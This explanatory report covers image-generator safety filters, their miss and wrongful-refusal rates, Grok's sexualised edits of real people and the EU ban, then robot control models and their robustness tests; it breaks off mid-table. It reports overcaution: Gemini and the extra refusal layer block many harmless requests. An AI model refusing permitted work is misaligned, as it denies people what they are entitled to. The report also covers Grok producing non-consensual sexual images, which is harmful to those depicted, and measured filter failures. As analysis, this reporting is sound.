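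Requests for deceptive images are difficult to refuse because the falsehood often isn't visible in the prompt. A picture of a politician in a hospital bed might illustrate a lie, a film script or a true story. To tell these apart, a filter would need current news and a way to infer the user's intent.

### The layers around OpenAI's generators

OpenAI describes its filters in more detail than outsiders could work out. For GPT-4o's image generator in 2025, OpenAI said the chat model could refuse to start the image tool. If it started the tool, classifiers checked the prompt and any uploaded picture. Other classifiers and a model trained to reason about OpenAI's rules then checked the finished image before the user saw it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes similar checks and adds an analysis of uploaded pictures and prompts together. This helps with edits, because a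 holiday photograph and an instruction to change someone's clothes may each look harmless alone.

The card for Images 2.0 gives the clearest account of how well the layers work. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce prohibited images and ran them through both modes of the system. A grading model judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. OpenAI then checked which of the prohibited images each layer would have caught.

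| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Judged to break the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Prompt check would catch | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Image check would catch | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| At least one would catch | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Neither would catch | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

The 27 prohibited images that the filters missed in instant mode are 3.9% of the prohibited images but only 0.9% of all images generated. OpenAI emphasises the second measure, by which 99.1% of outputs were safe in instant mode and 99.2% in thinking mode. Thinking mode produced far fewer prohibited images because OpenAI trained it to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, but the filters missed about three times as large a share of them. Perhaps the harmful requests that still produce prohibited images after this training are the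 subtle ones, which are also harder for the filters to detect.

Two layers help most if they miss different images. In instant mode, the prompt check missed 22.8% of the prohibited images and the image check missed 12.7%. If their misses were independent, 2.9% of the images, or about 20, would have gotten past both. The actual number was 27, so some images were difficult for both checks.

OpenAI compared two versions of Images 2.5, called Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0 on a fixed set of adversarial prompts.

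| System | Safe image | Blocked | Prohibited image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

In April's test, Images 2.0 let through 0.9%, not 1.64%. The prompts or the procedure must have changed, so comparing numbers from different cards doesn't show progress reliably. OpenAI also notes that none of the differences in the last column is statistically significant.

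This time it didn't publish the number of prompts, though for some categories the number can be inferred from the percentages. For sexual content, the three systems showed prohibited images in 0.52%, 1.04% and 2.07% of cases. The smallest total that fits is 193 prompts, which would mean one, two and four images. For extremism, the share fell from 2.56% for Images 2.0 to zero for both new models. The smallest total that fits is 39 prompts, which would mean a drop from one image to none.

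All these tests use a fixed list of prompts, but a person whose request fails can try another. Determined users sometimes get around filters, so a rate measured on a fixed list probably understates how often they succeed. But most people never make such requests, and OpenAI stresses that the figures don't represent ordinary use. OpenAI has since published a card for Images 2.6, which again covers safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance.

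#### Instructions in a picture

Better text rendering created a risk that earlier generators hardly posed. OpenAI tested whether Images 2.0 could draw an infographic that would help a novice make dangerous substances such as biological toxins. A biological weapons expert judged that a few of the images were accurate enough to potentially help. OpenAI then applied the safeguards it uses for models with high capability in biology, and tested its monitor on 772 images. It said the monitor's accuracy was comparable to that of its text filters but gave no figure.

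For Images 2.5, OpenAI switched to biology and cybersecurity questions written for language models, and had the image model write its reasoning and answer inside a picture. Neither version reached the company's "High" threshold, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards. These questions measure what the model knows, whereas for Images 2.0 an expert had judged more directly whether a particular picture would help someone cause harm.

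### Harmless requests that filters block

OpenAI's figures for how often harmful images get through are incomplete without the share of permitted requests that the system refuses, because a filter that blocked everything would never miss a harmful image. OpenAI published that share only for GPT-4o. It measured both missed harmful images and refusals of permitted requests on three sets of prompts, with and without the chat model's refusals.

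| Test prompts | Prohibited image, without and with refusals | Harmless request refused, without and with refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Written by outside testers | 4.5%, 2.9% | 5.9%, 14.4% |
| Written by software | 3.1%, 2.5% | 10.1%, 17.0% |
| Based on real-world use | 7.1%, 6.8% | 0.4%, 0.7% |

On the outside testers' prompts, the extra layer prevented 1.6 prohibited images per hundred and caused 8.5 more wrongful refusals. On the prompts based on real use, it lowered the rate of prohibited images by 0.3 points and raised the rate of wrongful refusals by the same amount. Because harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones, equal changes in the two rates mean many more wrongful refusals than prevented images.

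Suppose people make 4 billion requests a week, about the number of images reported in OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), and one request in a thousand seeks a prohibited image. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented. The calculation also assumes that the 2025 rates still hold and apply separately to harmful and harmless requests.

| Per week | Without the chat model's refusals | With them |
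|---|---|---|
| Prohibited images shown, from 4 million attempts | 284,000 | 272,000 |
| Harmless requests refused, from 3.996 billion | 16 million | 28 million |

The extra layer would stop 12,000 prohibited images and block 12 million harmless requests, or a thousand for each image stopped. If one request in a hundred were harmful, the ratio would be about a hundred to one. The true number of harmless requests blocked is probably lower, because OpenAI drew its test prompts from sensitive categories, and a request for a battlefield is much more likely to trigger a filter than one for a mountain lake. The volume is also uncertain, since The Next Web pointed out in September that nobody had independently audited OpenAI's count.

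A thousand refusals is clearly too many to prevent a poster with a rude joke, but most people would accept far more to prevent a sexual image of a child. A single overall rate can't reflect this difference, and OpenAI sets different thresholds for different harms. For instance, GPT-4o's safeguards included a classifier that checked whether an uploaded photograph showed a child, and OpenAI tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. The classifier recognised 97% of 1,113 photorealistic pictures of children, and 80% of the pictures it labelled as showing children actually did. It therefore missed about 33 children and wrongly labelled about 270 other pictures.

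OpenAI has instead loosened its rules on less serious matters. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reports that the company's earlier rules blocked requests such as "make the person heavier". Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behaviour at OpenAI, explained that the company wanted to give users more freedom and that the rule had implied that being heavier was offensive. DALL-E tried to block pictures of all public figures, but they can now be depicted unless they opt out.

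The later cards count a blocked adversarial prompt as a good result and include no tests of harmless prompts, so they can't show whether the balance has shifted. Training a model to make a safe picture instead of refusing makes this even harder to measure. If the system misreads an innocent request, the user may get an altered picture, which a count of refusals would not include.

Disclosure is especially weak for one of the most serious harms, images of child sexual abuse. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* reports that fewer than five companies sell classifiers that detect previously unknown images of this kind. Possessing the data needed to test them is illegal, and customers have few alternatives, so the sellers have little reason to publish error rates. OpenAI's list of safety publications now includes a model card for a classifier of its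 own.

### Marking where an image came from

Provenance marks help people identify generated images that have passed the filters. OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of where a file came from. With Images 2.5 it also adopted SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, which is an invisible pattern in the image itself. Metadata can hold a detailed history, but many websites discard it when a user uploads a file. The watermark holds less information but stays with the pixels. OpenAI acknowledges that no single method solves the problem, and its system card gives no detection rates for either mark.

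A detected mark is good evidence that a picture came from a particular company's system. A picture without one could come from a camera, a generator that adds no mark, or a marked file that has lost it, so a missing mark is weak evidence of origin. A mark shows only where an image came from, so a sexual image of a real person still harms that person even if it is labelled.

Marks also help only if someone checks for them. In January 2026, NewsGuard gave chatbots Sora videos without the visible watermark and asked whether they were real. ChatGPT failed to identify them as AI-generated in 92.5% of the tests, even though the same company made both products.

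According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), European Union law now requires providers to mark generated images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable format. Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. The marks must be robust and reliable only as far as technically feasible. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

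### Gemini's historical portraits

In February 2024, people who asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a German soldier in 1943 received images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Other users posted similarly inaccurate images of the US founding fathers. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people within weeks of launching the feature, and didn't begin to restore that ability until late August.

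Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests. The tuning for variety was a response to the kind of bias that Bianchi and Luccioni had measured the year before.

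A developer who measures only variety wouldn't notice this error, because the wrong portraits improve the score. OpenAI therefore ran a separate test for GPT-4o with prompts such as "the founding fathers", where the expected answer is fixed. GPT-4o matched it 97% of the time and DALL-E 3 92%. OpenAI considered the test saturated, though it didn't give the number of prompts.

Nobody knows how many of Gemini's historical pictures were wrong. Users went looking for bad examples once the first ones had spread, and they had no reason to post the accurate ones.

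### Grok and pictures of real people

From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results as public replies. According to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, the people depicted included Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister.

Outsiders could estimate how many images were sexualised because Grok posted them publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. From this sample, it estimated in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) that about 3 million of the images were sexualised and that about 23,000 of these appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated that at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million images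 posted over a similar period were sexualised.

The samples are too large for chance to explain the gap between 65% and 41%, so most of it must come from differences in what each group counted as sexualised. The figure for children rests on only about a hundred pictures in the sample, which gives a range of very roughly 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes in judging age. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) refers to millions of non-consensual images. The Center's findings can't support that claim, because the Center didn't examine the prompts and so couldn't tell edited photographs of real people from invented ones, though even a small fraction of 3 million would be a very large number of victims.

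These counts were possible only because Grok posted its replies publicly. If a private chatbot produced as many such images, outsiders would learn of them only when users shared them or victims complained. Incident records can therefore make a public system look worse than a private one that fails just as often.

On 9 January 2026, X began allowing only paying subscribers to generate images through Grok's public replies. Days later it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had opened an investigation into X on 12 January. California's attorney general opened one on 14 January, and the European Commission opened proceedings on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

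Most existing law dealt with people who share intimate images without consent or with platforms that host them. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove such an image once the person depicted reports it. This can limit a picture's spread, but it applies only after the picture exists.

### The European ban

The European Union responded by banning the systems themselves. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexual activity, without explicit consent, as well as child sexual abuse material.

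A general-purpose image generator can fall under the ban even if nobody designed it to make such images. Under the conditions Jarovsky describes, a provider breaks the rule if the images are the system's intended purpose, or if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical changes and the provider lacks adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" them. A user breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. An edit that doesn't expose more of the body or change the nature of a sexual act is exempt.

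The law thus makes a filter's reliability a legal question, but the quoted conditions don't specify an acceptable error rate. A generator that produces a prohibited image in 1% of hostile attempts might count as well protected, or its failures might count as reproducible, because a user who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one such image. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply and will take comments until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

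National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. On the ban's first day, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue, expects the ban to make large companies think harder about safeguards.

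Operators that exist only to make such images are harder to regulate. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day, according to a Politico report relayed by UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had yet to appoint the regulators that the AI Act requires, 15 months after the deadline, and eleven other countries had appointed only temporary ones.

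## How language and vision models control robots

A filter can block a generated image before anyone sees it, but a robot's movement takes effect while the robot is still performing it. Since 2022, researchers have given language models a growing role in producing these movements. At first the models only chose among ready-made skills, but later versions output motor commands directly. Most of these designs reuse methods from image generators and vision-language models.

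### Choosing from a list of skills

A language model asked to help with a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use to a robot that can't operate one. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, addressed this problem with SayCan, a Google system in which the language model can choose only from a fixed list of short skills. For each skill, the program multiplies two probabilities:

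score = P(the skill is a useful next step | instruction) × P(the skill succeeds | current situation)

The language model supplies the first. A separate network, trained on successful and failed attempts at each skill, estimates the second from the camera image. With invented numbers, a request for help with a spill might give these scores:

| Skill | Useful next step | Succeeds now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
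| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

No sponge is in view, so SayCan chooses "find a sponge", whereas the language model alone would choose "pick up the sponge". After the robot carries out the step, the program adds it to the text and scores the options again. Once a sponge is in view, picking it up is likely to succeed, so SayCan chooses that next. The loop ends when the model chooses "done".

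Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 instructions and had three people judge each plan and each performance. In the mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills, 84% of the plans were right and the robot completed 74% of the instructions. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%, so the new room worsened the robot's movements much more than its plans. Without the second probability, only 67% of the plans in the mock kitchen were right.

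The language model caused 65% of the errors. It often stopped too early on long requests, and it struggled with negation in requests such as "bring me a snack that isn't an apple", just as image generators struggle when asked for a room without a cat. The robot also failed to carry out some correct plans. When the researchers added skills for opening and closing drawers, the system planned all 21 test requests correctly but completed only a third of them.

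### Showing the room to the language model

SayCan's language model received no images, and the camera influenced SayCan's choices only through the estimates of success. *PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) put images into the language model itself. As in other vision-language models, each image's vectors are placed among the word embeddings, and in PaLM-E they can appear anywhere in a sentence. A user can therefore ask what happened between two images. Other measurements, such as an object's position and size, can enter the same way.

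PaLM-E still outputs text. It writes the next step, a separate controller turns that step into movement, and the model then receives a new camera image and can change the plan. SayCan lacked this kind of feedback and could miss that a skill had failed. But SayCan could pick only skills that the robot had, whereas PaLM-E has to work out from its training and the prompt which skills are available, and it can write a step that the robot can't perform. The largest version of PaLM-E had 562 billion parameters, but the robot could still do only what its small controllers had learned.

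### One arm command in 256 steps

RT-2, another Google model, replaced the separate controllers with a vision-language model that outputs movements as tokens, just as it outputs words (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023). Each command has eight numbers: one for whether the task is finished, three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for how far it opens. For every number except the first, the program divides the range of possible values into 256 equal bins and assigns a token to each.

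Suppose that a single command can move the gripper by up to 5 cm forward or backward. The range is then 10 cm, and each bin covers about 0.39 mm. The bin for a movement of 2 cm forward is

(2 + 5) / 10 × 256 = 179.2

which the program rounds down to bin 179. To move the arm, it converts the token back into the middle of that bin, 2.012 cm. Rounding has cost about 0.1 mm, and it can never cost more than about 0.2 mm within the range.

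The choice of range matters more. If one person jerked the arm by 50 cm during a demonstration, and the 256 bins had to cover 50 cm in both directions, each bin would be 3.9 mm wide. *OpenVLA* (2024), which presents an open model with 7 billion parameters, therefore sets the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training movements. Its language model had too few spare tokens to represent the bins, so *OpenVLA* overwrites the 256 tokens it used least.

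Training uses the ordinary next-token loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct token. If the correct token is bin 179, the loss is the same whether the model puts the remaining probability on bin 180 or bin 20. Generating action tokens is also slow. The largest RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, ran on remote servers and produced one to three commands a second, while OpenVLA produced about six on a single consumer graphics card. At six commands a second, an arm moving at 30 cm a second travels 5 cm between commands.

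### What RT-2 learned from the web

Robot data is scarce. RT-2's demonstrations came from 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen, while its web data included about a billion pairs of images and text. Brohan and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data during training so that the model wouldn't lose what it had learned from the web. They compared RT-2 with RT-1, a much smaller model trained on the same robot data but not built on a vision-language model.

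| Test | RT-1 | RT-2, 55 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 92% | 91% |
| Unseen objects, backgrounds and rooms | 32% | 62% |
| Instructions with concepts absent from the robot data | 17% | 60% |

The last row includes requests such as moving a can to the number 3 or to a person with glasses. RT-2 did worse when it first had to calculate, as in "move banana near the sum of two plus one", and succeeded in 25% of such trials.

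RT-2 had more than 1,500 times as many parameters as RT-1, but its size probably does not explain these gains. Among versions with 5 billion parameters, most of the gain came from what the model had learned before it controlled a robot. The version trained from scratch succeeded in 9% of trials under unseen conditions, while one that started from a trained vision-language model reached 42%. Keeping web data in the training mixture raised this to 44%.

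RT-2 gained knowledge of objects, symbols and words from web data, but Brohan and colleagues found that this data gave the robot no new movements. RT-2 did poorly at wiping with a towel, folding a towel or grasping an object by its handle. In tests of pushing unfamiliar objects, a smaller version of the model went to the right object but couldn't control it. A pen rolled off the table, and the robot pushed a banana at a point far from its centre of mass.

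A captioned photograph can teach a model what a strawberry looks like, but it doesn't record how hard to squeeze one. RT-2 received a camera image and an instruction, and it output positions and rotations. Neither its inputs nor its outputs included touch or force, so it could detect a crumpling paper cup only from the camera image.

According to *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), OpenVLA receives the current image at each step but no earlier ones, so it can't tell how fast a ball is rolling or whether the robot has already tried the same grasp twice.

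Web data also lacks information about the robot's own body. Bin 179 may mean 2 cm forward on one arm and something else on another, and photographs of kitchens don't show how far a particular robot's elbow bends. OpenVLA reports that the pretrained image encoder also needed further training on robot data, and suggests that the original version may have lacked the fine spatial detail that precise control requires.

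### Generating smooth movements

In 2024 the start-up Physical Intelligence replaced action tokens with flow matching, the straight-line method that many image generators use. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, trained their model to generate 50 future actions at once, which they call an action chunk. It starts from random numbers and moves them toward a usable chunk in ten steps:

A_next = A + 0.1 × v(A, o)

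Here A is the unfinished chunk and v is the velocity that the network predicts. The observation o consists of two or three camera images, the instruction and the current joint angles, so π0 does get some information about its own body. (The paper prints the training target for v as noise minus action, which has the wrong sign for this rule.)

This removes the rounding and allows up to 50 actions a second. The 3-billion-parameter vision-language model processes the images and instruction only once per chunk, and a smaller 300-million-parameter network, called the action expert, performs the ten steps.

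Flow matching also works for tasks with more than one good solution. Suppose half of the demonstrations move a cup around the left side of a vase and half around the right. A network trained to predict the average movement would steer the cup into the vase. Flow matching starts from random noise, and different noise can lead to a path on either side. Action tokens share this advantage because a model that predicts them can assign high probability to two separate movements.

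However, a robot that carried out a whole chunk before taking another image would spend that time acting on an old one. At 50 actions a second, a 50-action chunk takes one second.

Later models often combine the two approaches. X Square Robot (2026), the maker of the open model Wall-OSS-0.5, says action tokens teach its vision-language model about movement during training, while flow matching produces the movements on the robot. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) modified OpenVLA to output continuous numbers directly. The vision-language models inside such systems are now much smaller than RT-2's. Most have 2 to 4 billion parameters, according to *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026).

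### A planner above the controller

A model that has to keep an arm moving has little time to reason. Google DeepMind split the work between two models in Gemini Robotics 1.5 in 2025. It kept this division in Gemini Robotics 2, which Parada (2026) announced in July in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. Gemini Robotics 2 itself is a VLA that controls the body. A separate reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans the task and directs the VLA. Dutchcowboys' *Gemini Robotics 2* reports that ER 2 adjusts the plan when a step fails and handles tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

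SayCan had a similar division, but its controller could perform only the skills on a predefined list. A VLA accepts instructions in ordinary language, so the planner can send instructions that aren't on such a list.

An experiment with π0.7, which Physical Intelligence presented in April 2026, suggests how much the planner matters. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded in loading a sweet potato into an air fryer 5% of the time without instructions on how to proceed and 95% of the time with human guidance. The controller could therefore make nearly all the movements, but it lacked the sequence of steps. Exame adds that the model can't carry out a long task, such as making toast, from one command.

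It is less clear whether π0.7 had combined old skills in a new way. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the company found two training episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer. In another dataset the company used, a robot arm opened an air fryer's drawer and put a bottle inside, which is close to the sweet potato task. The company concedes that it can hardly determine which tasks are new because it has so much training data. The same doubt applies to image generators that draw a famous test prompt correctly.

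Dividing the work also makes failures harder to trace. If a robot puts a cup on the wrong shelf, the planner may have named the wrong shelf, or the controller may have not followed a correct instruction. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for models that combine high-level decisions with low-level control.

### Learned simulators

A world model predicts how a scene will change. For a robot, it estimates

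P(next frame | current frame, movement)

and can feed each predicted frame back in to produce a longer video. In June 2026 Alibaba announced Qwen-RobotWorld, which it had trained on 8.6 million pairs of video and text. Alibaba's *Entering the physical AI era* gives two uses: making synthetic videos to train other robot models, and simulating a movement before the robot makes it. π0.7 uses a small world model differently. While the robot works, the world model draws a picture of what the next intermediate result should look like, and the controller tries to reach it.

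DYNA-2, a robot-control model from Dyna Robotics (2026), learns to predict both the next video frame and the next action. The company trained it on more than a million hours of first-person video of people. It says that enlarging this training, while keeping the later robot-specific training the same, raised success on high-precision manufacturing tasks from 20% to between 80% and 90%. The video shows how hands move over time, which captioned photographs can't, but it doesn't record how hard the hands press. A robot's joints also differ from a person's, and DYNA-2 still needs a few hours of further training to adapt to a new robot.

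Simulation lets a robot discard a bad attempt before acting, much as a user of an image generator can discard a bad image. A system could simulate ten ways of lifting a glass and carry out the best one. This only helps if the predictions are accurate. The small video models that Kang and colleagues trained on moving balls made errors about ten times as large outside their training range as inside it. A world model trained mostly on successful grasps may show the glass staying in a grip from which a real one would slip. Developers who then test a controller inside that world model will overestimate the controller's reliability.

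### What the makers claim and publish

The leading systems of 2026 come with figures from their own makers, and the figures measure different things.

| System | Result reported by its maker | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-OSS-0.5 (May) | Average progress of 53.6 on unseen tasks | Open |
| Qwen-RobotManip (June) | First place on RoboChallenge, a test on real robots | Pilot customers |
| Gemini Robotics 2 (July) | 89.6% success at precise insertion, 78.9% at packing tools | Early partners |
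| π0.7 (April) | 80% success at folding shirts on an arm with no folding data of its own | The company offers its latest models through a trial service |

Wall-OSS-0.5's score counts partial progress, so it can't be compared with a success rate. Exame notes that the lack of widely accepted benchmarks makes Physical Intelligence's claims hard to check from outside. The company does offer one useful comparison. The 80% figure matched what experienced human operators achieved when they first tried to fold shirts by remote control on the same arm.

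Gemini Robotics 2 got both scores in the table with ordinary two-fingered grippers. In a test of multi-fingered control reported by Dutchcowboys, it succeeded in 36% of attempts to screw something into a lamp holder and 92% of attempts to unscrew it. Screwing in requires lining up the parts and catching the threads, which people do largely by feel. The results are consistent with touch being a weak point, but two tasks are too few to establish that. *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) also describes dexterity as lagging behind, and *Gemini Robotics 2* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Google wants to improve the robot's speed.

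Adapting a model to a new robot body has become easier. Google says that the version of its model that runs on the robot needs fewer than 200 examples and a few hours to adapt. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) describes adaptation as a service. A customer uploads examples of a task, and the company trains the model further on its own computers and sends commands to the customer's robot over a network.

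中村 (2026), in *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業*, names two of Physical Intelligence's partners. One folds laundry in a San Francisco shop, and the other packs orders in warehouses. Some early uses ran into connection problems, and customers still have to test the robot on site and deal with its failures. The company says that real-world applications "are not easy", and Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, reports that it had no revenue in late October.

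Physical Intelligence has published π0 and its successor π0.5, which outsiders can run and study, but it keeps its newest models on its own servers. Independent tests may therefore involve a model a generation or more behind the one a customer uses.

### Errors that change the next input

A robot's mistake changes what its camera sees next. If the gripper stops 1 cm to the left of a cup, the next image shows the gripper beside the cup, and the model has to respond to that scene. Xiao and colleagues describe this as a closed loop, in which an early error affects later states and observations as well as the immediate action. When an image generator picks a bad token, the rest of the picture also has to fit with it, but the prompt stays the same.

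The loop can also help, because the model can close the gap if the camera shows it. But skilled people rarely miss the cup, so their demonstrations contain few examples of recovering from a miss. Black and colleagues therefore trained π0 first on a large and varied collection that included mistakes and corrections, and then on cleaner demonstrations. They argue that a model needs the first set to learn to recover from mistakes and the second to learn to work efficiently.

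A simple model shows how much recovery matters. Suppose every command adds an error of 0.2 mm in the same direction, and the robot issues 120 commands, or six a second for 20 seconds. Each new error is

new error = k × old error + 0.2 mm

where k depends on how the model responds to being slightly off course.

| Response to an existing error | k | Error after 120 commands |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a tenth of it each time | 0.90 | 2 mm |
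| Leaves it unchanged | 1.00 | 24 mm |
| Makes it 2% larger each time | 1.02 | 98 mm |

All three robots are equally accurate on a single command from the correct position, so a test that only compares a model's outputs with recorded demonstrations would rate them the same, even though the third ends up almost 10 cm off. OpenVLA used such a measure during training and found that performance on real robots kept improving until the model predicted over 95% of the action tokens correctly. Even at 95%, all seven tokens of a command would be right only about 70% of the time if their errors were independent. Many of the wrong tokens may be off by just one bin, so only trials on a robot can show how much the errors matter.

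Retrying works only if the first attempt leaves the scene intact. The robot can pick up a dropped sponge, but it can't reach a pen that has rolled off the table. Someone who wants one good picture can generate ten and delete the bad ones, but a robot that fails to pour a drink may leave a spill each time. Stopping isn't always safe either. An arm on a table can usually freeze safely, but a humanoid that freezes mid-step may fall over.

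## Robot trials under changed conditions

A robot that succeeds in nine out of ten trials may depend on the camera never moving and the cup always standing in the same spot. To test this, researchers change one of these conditions and run the trial again. A simulator lets them do this thousands of times while keeping everything else fixed. Physical trials are slower and harder to repeat exactly, but only they include real friction, slipping and spills.

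### One change at a time

Many simulated tests build on LIBERO, a collection of tasks for a simulated robot arm. Its four main suites contain ten tasks each, and the best models complete more than 90% of them. But LIBERO tests models on the same tasks, objects and instructions they were trained on, and the objects' positions change so little that people can hardly see the difference.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes and tested OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5 with 50 attempts at each task. All three models failed most attempts when the objects started in different positions. The paper's summary overstates the drop by putting success at 0.0%. On the LIBERO-Goal suite, π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of attempts after the objects had moved, while OpenVLA and π0 never did.

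Some of the failures looked like replayed movements. When the researchers replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the gripper closed on air where the bottle usually stood.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of seven kinds of change on ten models. The table shows results for π0 and two versions of OpenVLA-OFT, the variant of OpenVLA that outputs continuous numbers.

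| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 95% | 94% |
| Position of the external camera | 60% | 17% | 16% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37% | 44% | 7% |
| Wording of the instruction | 82% | 73% | 61% |
| Lighting | 86% | 68% | 80% |
| Background | 92% | 93% | 79% |
| Image noise | 77% | 51% | 79% |
| Layout of the objects | 77% | 72% | 70% |

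Changing only the robot's starting pose cut π0's success from 94% to 7%. A model that had learned to bring the gripper to a bowl from anywhere would have lost much less. The wrist camera helps because its view moves with the gripper and doesn't depend on where the external camera is placed. When Fei and colleagues blacked out only the external camera, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. When they blacked out both cameras, success fell almost to zero.

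*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer or improved models in 93,800 simulated attempts. It applied 22 kinds of disturbance, one at a time and at three strengths, to all 40 tasks. The models' success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. On average, the models kept 33% of their normal success rate when part of the camera image was blocked, which was the worst disturbance, and 78% when an extra object was in the scene.

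Models with the same score under normal conditions could perform differently when conditions changed. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both completed 95% of the undisturbed tasks, but under disturbance GR00T-N1.7 completed 57% and AVA-VLA 50%. Under the strongest motion blur, π0.5 kept less than 1% of its normal success rate, while TBD-VLA kept about 68%. A buyer whose robot has to work while its camera moves would learn more from the motion blur results than from the averages.

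The averages also depend on how strong the researchers make each disturbance. In LIBERO-MOR, models kept more of their success when the disturbance affected the movement commands (61%) than when it affected the images (55%). Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *RobustVLA*. Random noise equal to 2.5% of a command's allowed range cut π0's success to 52%, and noise of 5% cut it to zero. This fits how small movement errors build up, since each one also changes the next camera image.

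Newer models still struggle with hidden objects. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested five models on manipulation tasks that require some common sense, without training them on those tasks. None succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. On the physical reasoning tasks, success was below 20% when something covered or partly hid the target, and zero when the target was inside a container. No model could keep track of an object that had gone out of sight, which the researchers attribute to the models being unable to use earlier observations. The models also tended to fail in the same ways despite their different designs, so using a second model as a backup would help less than their separate success rates suggest.

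### Whether the robot follows the instruction

In the LIBERO-Plus table, rewording the instruction lowered success relatively little. Either the models understand many phrasings, or they hardly use the instruction. Fei and colleagues tested which was true by deleting the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the object suite, and its success dropped substantially only on the suite of long tasks.

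That result shows that the model can succeed without the instruction, but not that it would fail to follow one. The researchers therefore changed the target as well, for example from "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", with both items in the scene. Success fell nearly to zero, and the robot often carried out the original task instead. This suggests a fixed link between the scene and the movement, and not just that the new task was harder. Zhou and colleagues saw the same behavior when they replaced an instruction with "xxx" and the arm still reached for the salad dressing.

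The training data can explain this, much as they explain answers about missing images. If a scene always comes with the same task in training, the camera image is enough to identify the task, so using the instruction doesn't lower the training loss. In a better test, several tasks start from scenes that look alike, so the model can tell which one to do only from the instruction.

A model that largely ignores the instruction can still outscore a larger one. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared π0.5 with ACT, a smaller model with no training on web data, on 28 simulated tasks. ACT's success rate hardly changed when the researchers removed the instruction or replaced it with random words. Yet on undisturbed two-armed tasks, ACT succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 13% for π0.5.

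π0.5 did react to the wording:

| Instruction given to the two-armed π0.5 | Loss of success relative to the normal instruction |
|---|---|
| Same meaning in other words | 64% |
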